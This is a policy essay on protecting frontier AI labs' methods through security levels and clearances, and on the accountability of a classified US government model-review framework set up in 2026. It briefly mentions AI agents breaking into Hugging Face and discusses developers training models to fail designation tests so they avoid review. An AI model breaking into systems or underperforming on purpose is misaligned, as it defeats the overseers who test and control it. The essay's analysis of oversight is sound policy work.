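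RAND's earlier framework could be simpler because it dealt with model weights, which a company keeps only on servers, never on laptops, from level 2 upward. A company can't confine its methods this way, because they are also in documents, messages and people's memories. The most valuable methods aren't necessarily the hardest to steal, and some are visible from outside. For example, anyone who used the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, could see that the idea worked. A company might therefore reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and only level 2 for its methods.

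### How companies already handle government secrets

American defence contractors already work under a system for protecting classified information. A company needs a facility clearance before any employee may see such information, and a government agency or a cleared contractor must sponsor it for one. According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete and publishes no processing time.

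A company's key managers must get personal clearances before the company can get its own. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide, adds that the agency must address any foreign ownership, control or influence. This could take a long time for an AI company with large foreign investors.

Each employee who will handle secrets then needs a personal clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reports that contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret one. For Top Secret, starting the process takes 20 days, the investigation 97 and the decision 126. Investigators used to recheck people about every five years, but automated checks now run continuously to detect new problems.

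A clearance makes somebody eligible to see secrets, but they can see a particular secret only if they also have a "need to know", meaning that their job requires it. RAND's compartments apply the same rule inside a laboratory.

The 243-day wait is about eight months, so a researcher hired to improve a new method might not get her clearance until competitors had caught up. The government could shorten the wait by giving AI laboratories priority. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), DCSA had more than 152,000 investigations pending, up from 98,000 in January. Another 3,000 investigations for AI companies would add only about 2%. The agencies could also let people start on preliminary approval, as about 80% of those they vet already do, but some people would then see secrets before their background checks were complete.

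### Researchers who could not get clearances

Citizenship is a harder problem than waiting times. Only US citizens, including naturalised ones, can get ordinary clearances, and the government gives others limited access only in rare cases. RAND's level 5 likewise rules out routine sharing with foreign staff.

American AI research relies heavily on people from abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, examined a sample of researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2019. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. All 11 researchers Meta named when it announced its Superintelligence Lab in 2025 were immigrants. Seven were born in China, according to The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives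 American research* (2025).

Many foreign-born researchers have become citizens, so these numbers don't measure how many would be excluded. In a laboratory of 1,000 researchers with the same backgrounds as the NeurIPS sample, about 690 would have earned their first degree abroad. About 230 of them couldn't get ordinary clearances if two-thirds are now citizens, rising to about 460 if only one-third are.

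EIG's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* gives a much lower figure, estimating that people on the main visa for skilled workers hold 4.3% of American AI jobs. But that figure covers a far broader workforce than the leading laboratories, and it leaves out permanent residents, who also can't get ordinary clearances. EIG also reports that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields come from abroad, so laboratories would have fewer new graduates to choose from.

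A classification law could include exemptions like the one for Anthropic's foreign employees in June 2026, but each exemption would weaken the protection against a planted employee.

Strict rules could also send knowledge abroad. Sheehan and Zhuang found that of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still worked at one six years later and only ten had moved to Chinese institutions. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi. Nothing suggests that security rules drove him away, but his career shows how much knowledge one researcher can legally take home. A law that made dozens of others leave American laboratories might help China more than several successful thefts would.

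In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who leads CSET and once sat on OpenAI's board, recommends "a scalpel" instead of broad measures against immigrants. Toner wants companies to identify the few people who shouldn't have access to sensitive secrets and to monitor everyone who does have access. This approach is fairer and probably more effective, since citizens can sell secrets too, but it would be difficult under a clearance system that starts by excluding non-citizens.

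### Aschenbrenner's warning and what followed

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for locking down the laboratories in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as people, within a few years, and thought the country that led in it would have a decisive military advantage. Theft of the finished weights could erase that lead, but Aschenbrenner considered theft of methods more urgent because the laboratories were already developing the methods AGI would need. He expected these secrets to help as much as having 10 to 100 times the computing power, and predicted that China would get the most important ones within 12 to 24 months.

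Aschenbrenner thought the secrets could be protected. Thousands of people had access to them, but he estimated that only dozens needed the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms such as Jane Street also have secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and they have kept their advantage. But he thought stopping a determined state would require data centres with no outside connection, secure government-style offices for all researchers, intensive vetting and regular test attacks by the NSA. He argued that only the government could provide that much security.

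AI companies' security seems to have improved since 2024, when Aschenbrenner wrote that Google DeepMind, perhaps the best-protected laboratory, admitted to having only the most basic measures. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* now puts the leading companies at roughly level 3 on RAND's scale, which is enough to protect against criminal gangs and disloyal employees but not strong states. It also describes a serious lapse in April 2026, when unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access on the day Anthropic launched the restricted programme for it.

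Toner lists other known thefts. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023 and learned about its methods. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding of stealing confidential information from Google, much of it about AI chips. In April, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories. That breach and the one at Anthropic both involved outside firms, so a laboratory also has to check its suppliers' security.

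The government has moved more slowly. At a House hearing in July 2026, former officials said that efforts to counter foreign spying had not kept up with China. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the White House had told security agencies to help protect advanced AI but had not given them a dedicated counterintelligence plan like the one for quantum research.

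Nobody outside the intelligence services can tell whether Aschenbrenner's prediction about stolen breakthroughs came true. He expected American companies to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked, and in 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were only about four months behind on general tests. Theft could explain the small gap, but so could distillation or good research. Toner warns against assuming that China's progress comes only from theft, because its scientists are innovative. To the extent that they can find the same methods themselves, secrecy gains less time than Aschenbrenner hoped.

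### How much slower research would be

Secrecy slows research because researchers can't freely ask colleagues for help or take work home. Aschenbrenner argued that it is better to advance at 90% of full speed than to lose the entire lead to thieves. He also thought that tightening security gradually would disrupt research less than a sudden crackdown later.

Aschenbrenner's comparison leaves out the progress that rivals make on their own. If a laboratory eight months ahead slows down by 10% while its competitors work at full speed, its lead shrinks by 1.2 months in a year, to 6.8 months. If the security works perfectly, the slowdown is worthwhile whenever the chance of losing the whole lead to theft that year would otherwise have been above 15%. Aschenbrenner thought the risk was much higher than that.

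The strictest measures could slow research much more. If they slowed it by 30%, the laboratory would lose 3.6 months of its lead each year, and the break-even risk would rise to 45%. Competitors would catch up in just over two years even without any theft. Nobody has measured the slowdown at RAND's higher security levels. The RAND experts mostly agreed that those levels offer strong protection at a high cost, but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

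### Fewer people to notice mistakes

Compartments also keep researchers from correcting each other. Dr Chen at level 5 sees a short summary and can't ask a follow-up question, so she may not notice that the recipe fails with her data. A similar mistake about a model's safety could be much more serious.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, fears that only a few dozen people would check whether a secretly trained AGI pursued the goals its makers intended. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, he argues that company leaders and a few officials would then decide which warnings to take seriously, with very little outside criticism. He used to think openness would make the race more dangerous, but he came to believe that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could and that China would probably learn the secrets anyway. He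 notes that Stalin learned about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept secret from Congress.

Kokotajlo proposes that companies publish their models' test results and explain why they believe the models are safe, without publishing the weights. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, including those that a company uses only internally.

People who favour secrecy can accept much of this. Toner points out that outsiders mostly need to know what a model can do, what goals its developers train it to pursue and why they think their precautions are good enough. Those facts overlap very little with the methods a competitor would steal. Where they do overlap, an auditor could work inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

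This is a good answer for people who review safety decisions, but less so for people who study how training goes wrong. RAND's example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. The method makes models more useful and better at doing what people intend. Because its inventors published it, researchers elsewhere could study its faults and try to fix them. If officials had classified it, the inventors' employers would have had to find those faults alone.

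Aschenbrenner's plan would also make outside testing much harder. He wanted the servers that run AGI to be as isolated as those that train it, so researchers would have to visit the building to test it. The company also couldn't sell access over the internet. If it relied on revenue from customers, it would need to sell them separate, weaker models or get government funding.

His best reply to Kokotajlo is that a lead of a year or two gives a laboratory time to make a dangerous system safe, whereas a lead of a month or two forces it to rush. The longer lead improves safety only if the laboratory uses the time for safety work, and outsiders could hardly tell whether it did if development were secret.

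### What companies can do without the government

A company can reach RAND's levels 1 to 3 by itself. It can restrict sensitive work to the teams that need it, screen new employees, separate its networks and check its suppliers. These steps provide much of the protection against criminals and disloyal staff without excluding foreigners or outside researchers. Level 2 also includes protection for whistleblowers, which matters more as fewer people can see the work.

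Toner says state employment law may discourage companies from intensively vetting and monitoring staff. Company lawyers also advise against sharing too much information with competitors about attacks, in case officials treat it as illegal collusion. The government could solve both problems with guidance or narrow legislation, without classifying anything. It could also warn companies about particular threats, though some employees would need clearances to receive the details.

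Competition discourages companies from going much further. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that keeping weights safe would require level 5 security, but that even a cautious company shouldn't adopt it alone, partly because less careful rivals would overtake it. Only the government could require every American laboratory to accept the same delays, and it can't impose them on Chinese laboratories.

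Levels 4 and 5 probably need government help. Private firms can't issue security clearances, threaten leakers with prison for revealing state secrets, or match the NSA's knowledge of foreign spies. They would also need a sponsor to get a facility clearance, and Anthropic might have trouble finding one because the Pentagon has called it a supply-chain risk.

The government could limit these demands to the most dangerous work. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) proposes clearances and state secrecy for the highest-risk models and the methods behind them. Other models would face lighter rules, and federal money would help pay for security. Arnold, a political scientist who has written about the harms of excessive secrecy, also supports a bill that would have the NSA write a security guide for the laboratories.

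Even a well-funded company couldn't reach level 5 quickly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that setting up secure buildings and a cleared workforce would take years. They advise companies that may need such protection to start planning now.

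## Whether secret government review can be held to account

Officials have kept private the rules the US government uses to decide which AI models to examine before release, so most developers can't read them, whereas a researcher with a security clearance can at least read the rules she has agreed to. The tests are also classified. The United States has half a century of experience in overseeing secret programmes but has applied little of it to AI.

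### The order of 2 June 2026

The legal basis is the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its section on reviewing models gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, 60 days to produce two things.

The "classified benchmarking process" is a set of secret tests of a model's hacking ability, with a threshold above which the model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA and White House advisers, which could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model exceeds it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the phrase as covering both, so the same official would set the standard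 and apply it.

The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

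The order's section on models states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, but another clause preserves every power that agencies already have. The Commerce Department therefore didn't breach the order when it used export law against Anthropic ten days later, although the effect was much like licensing.

Another clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government. The order has no procedure for resolving disagreements between a developer and the testers, no right of appeal and no duty to report to Congress.

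Breaking Defense (2026), a military news site, observed that companies can't opt out of the NSA's role. That is true of the benchmarking, since the agency can test any model it can obtain, including one already on sale. But the order doesn't compel companies to hand over unreleased models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) says the final decision belongs to an intelligence agency, not a civilian body. The Commerce Department already had a civilian testing body, CAISI, which made agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The order never mentions CAISI, though it requires consultation with CAISI's parent agency. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) adds that CAISI had to take down an announcement of new agreements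 while the White House was working on the order.

The NSA is an obvious choice for judging a model's hacking skill, because few organisations know more about hacking. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so it may want to use the abilities it is assessing. In the 1990s, its interest in reading foreign messages helped keep American encryption weak. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's job by statute and put CAISI in charge of evaluation.

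### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. Officials also withheld the framework itself, although it was not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

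The next day officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies among those present. But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, says smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Both reports could be right if a few small companies attended and most did not.

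The public knows about the contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. By their account in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and neither of those terms is clearly defined. During the review, the developer must limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to sell.

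Testing a nearly finished model makes sense because an early version may behave quite differently. But the review then misses what happens earlier, such as OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face.

*White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies most likely to be covered, while Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX might not be. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports the exemption for open models. The exemption is odd because officials review models that a company could later withdraw but skip open models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

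The exemption does less harm while open models trail closed ones by six or seven months in hacking. The term "state-of-the-art" is a bigger problem, because it depends on how a model compares with its rivals rather than on the damage it could do. If a model can hack hospitals this year and next year's best models are twice as good, a new model with this year's ability would no longer be state-of-the-art. It might then escape review even if hospitals were no safer. The classified threshold may prevent this by setting a fixed level of ability, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

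### How reviews have worked since June

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was the first prominent model to go through a review before its general release. On 26 June the company limited it to a few partners at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI launched the model the next day, 13 days after the limited release. On 21 July Google said the government had seen its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

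Those reviews happened before officials had finished the framework. Thirteen days is a modest delay for a safety check, but outsiders can't judge whether the check was any good because they don't know what the model had to do to pass.

The White House added a second layer on 29 September, when six companies signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to companies as "police yourselves".

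Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, so an intelligence official leads this body too. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). By early December the force had given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

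Auditors will let more people notice a problem. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor has some influence over what the auditor finds, and an audit of the company doesn't show whether the government applied its own tests fairly. In mid-October it was still unclear whether the unpublished framework stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress. Some of those governments test models themselves.

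### Reasons to keep the tests secret

Secret tests are harder to cheat on, because developers can't train for questions they haven't seen. Developers cheat on public benchmarks to score higher, but in a government review they might be tempted to score lower. A company that wanted to avoid a delay might train its model to fail the tasks that trigger designation, which would be much easier if it knew what they were.

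The tests could also help attackers. A realistic test of hacking may use flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and a list of the attacks that worry officials most shows where defences are weak. Some of the testers' knowledge comes from spying. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* names classified intelligence and secure computing among the government resources that no private company can replicate. That intelligence lets testers make the relevant comparison, between a model and what foreign hackers already do.

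Companies also share more in confidence. The Congressional Research Service expects participants to face probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of attempts to make it misbehave. No company would answer fully if its competitors could read the replies. In the same analysis, the Service warns that storing such details on federal computers creates a target for thieves, so confidentiality helps only if the government's security is good.

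These are strong reasons for hiding the test questions and the companies' files, but weak ones for hiding the framework. Officials could publish who must submit a model, how long they may keep it, who decides and what the decision can lead to, without revealing the tests. They left the framework unclassified, so they have not formally decided that publishing it would damage national security. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, called the decision to withhold it "baffling".

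Whether to publish the exact threshold is a harder question, because a company that knew the threshold could stop just below it. Officials could instead publish a description, such as the ability to take over a company network without human help, and keep the scoring secret.

### Who gains from unpublished rules

In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release the framework. Stan reports that Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, which argues that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, found the same complaint among smaller developers.

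For now, the complaint is only partly right. Many companies with less advanced models seem likely to fall outside the review, so they can release when they like while OpenAI waits. The disadvantage comes later, for a start-up whose next model might qualify. It can't plan its launch or tell investors how long a review will take, and none of its staff attended the White House meetings.

The choice of trusted partners leaves more room for favouritism. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to a security company, and the Federation of American Scientists notes that no criteria exist for who should get it. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly treating the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while turning down the Democratic National Committee. It also imagines a president holding back one company's model while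 approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. Neither is known to have happened, but under the present rules outsiders could not tell if it had.

The Center also argues that the system is "voluntary" in name only. The evidence for this is good but limited. The government got two Anthropic models withdrawn by threatening penalties, and OpenAI accepted a limited release two weeks later. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterwards. Kessler, the head of export controls, had given companies a similar warning in July.

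The arrangement gives a company less recourse than a licensing system would. If an official refuses a licence, the applicant can ask for reasons and perhaps challenge the decision in court. A company that agrees to delay a model has no official decision to challenge, because on paper the delay was its own choice. The company's consent also keeps the scheme within the order's disclaimer.

### How secret programmes are checked elsewhere

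American intelligence agencies answer to congressional committees, inspectors general and, for some kinds of surveillance, a secret court. Each of these overseers has caught serious wrongdoing, but usually late.

The House and Senate created permanent intelligence committees in the 1970s, after a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church found that the NSA had been collecting Americans' international telegrams for decades. The Senate committee's best-known success is its study of the CIA's treatment of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Committee staff reviewed more than six million pages of records, and the summary published in December 2014 concluded that the agency had misled Congress. But the CIA had not briefed the full committee on its interrogation methods until September 2006, hours before President George W. Bush told the public about the secret prisons.

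Even a well-informed member of Congress may be unable to do much. At a public hearing in March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said no. Wyden knew from classified briefings that the answer was wrong, but he could not lawfully say why. The public found out three months later, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about the collection of telephone records.

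An inspector general works inside an agency and can read its files. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. His staff then examined 25 other applications for which the FBI could produce its supporting files and found apparent errors in all 25, which nobody outside the government could have done. But a president can remove inspectors general. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them in one night, without giving Congress the notice that the law requires.

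The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress set up in 1978, is the closest example of advance review. Its judges usually hear only the government's side. Between 1979 and 2012 they refused 11 of roughly 34,000 applications, about 0.03%, and critics called the court a rubber stamp. That figure doesn't count applications that officials rewrote after a judge objected. The court tracked those for three months in 2013 and found that about 24% of applications had changed substantially.

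The court has shown independence. In 2011 Judge John Bates ruled that part of the NSA's collection of internet traffic was unconstitutional. But a judge without technical staff depends on the agency for the facts, and Bates could rule as he did only because the government had belatedly told him how the system worked. He complained that this was the third time in under three years that officials had substantially misdescribed a major programme.

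The secret court's worst failure was to accept, in secret from 2006, that a law about obtaining "relevant" business records allowed the NSA to collect records of nearly every American's telephone calls. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the law did not allow this. A few weeks later Congress ended the programme, told the secret court to appoint outside lawyers to argue in important cases, and told the government to publish significant rulings where it could.

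Some of these checks could already be used on model review. The NSA answers to the intelligence committees and has its own inspector general, so either could examine how the director designates models. The surveillance court has no role, because testing a model isn't surveillance. Oversight is also likely to increase now that Democrats have won the November elections. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a note from the law firm WilmerHale, advises AI companies to review their dealings with the government and prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. If a committee can't get the framework from the White House, it could ask a company that has read it.

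### What accountable review would need

Those failures suggest which safeguards to build in from the start. The most important is a statute, because a president can cancel an executive order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's, and this order gives developers no rights. The telephone-records case shows that the government's interpretation of the statute must also be public. Otherwise officials can interpret a modest power very broadly without anyone noticing.

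A written standard should describe levels of dangerous ability instead of a model's rank among its rivals. The government needs enough technical staff with clearances to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI, under which a developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline. The testers' capacity limits how strong such a review can be. The June order has a similar weakness, since it relies on existing budgets and its 30-day period ends whether or not the testers have finished.

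Independent testers matter because a single set of results can mislead. Suppose the threshold is solving 60% of 50 hacking tasks. A model with a 55% chance of solving each task should fall short, but it would reach 60% by luck in more than a quarter of test runs. With 200 tasks, that would happen about 9% of the time. If the NSA sets the test, runs it and decides what the score means, nobody else can ask for a second run.

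The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Unlike an auditor hired to meet the December deadline, they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

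A developer should also get reasons when officials ask it to delay or change a model. Someone at the company with a security clearance could read the classified part, and the rest of management could get a summary. An appeal would have to be fast, because open models might have caught up by the time of a ruling six months later. A judge could hear the appeal, with a security-cleared lawyer arguing against the government, as the surveillance court now allows in important cases.

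The government could publish totals with almost no loss of secrecy. It already publishes how many secrecy orders the patent office imposes each year, and those orders are much more secret than a product launch. For AI models, a count of refusals would mislead for the same reason that the surveillance court's did. It would be more useful to publish how many models were submitted, designated, changed and delayed, and how long each delay lasted.

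| Requirement | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Statute | No. The review rests on an executive order |
| Written standard | Partly. One exists, but the threshold is classified and the framework unpublished |
| Cleared technical staff | Partly. The NSA has them, but the order brings no new money and gives CAISI no role |
| Independent testers | No for the NSA's decisions. Developers must hire their own auditors by 31 December |
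| Reasons given to the company | Partly. Officials may share assessments "as appropriate" but don't have to |
| Appeal | No |
| Public totals | No |

Three bills in Congress would fill some of these gaps. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, in effect turning the present practice into law. Both it and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would rely on independent organisations for testing, and the FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside the companies and hold models to government safety standards.

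The draft SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act passed, while most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. A quick emergency power is reasonable when a model may already be dangerous. But unless the right to be given reasons and to appeal starts on the same day, developers could spend those 18 months under much the same arrangement as now, except that a statute would authorize it.
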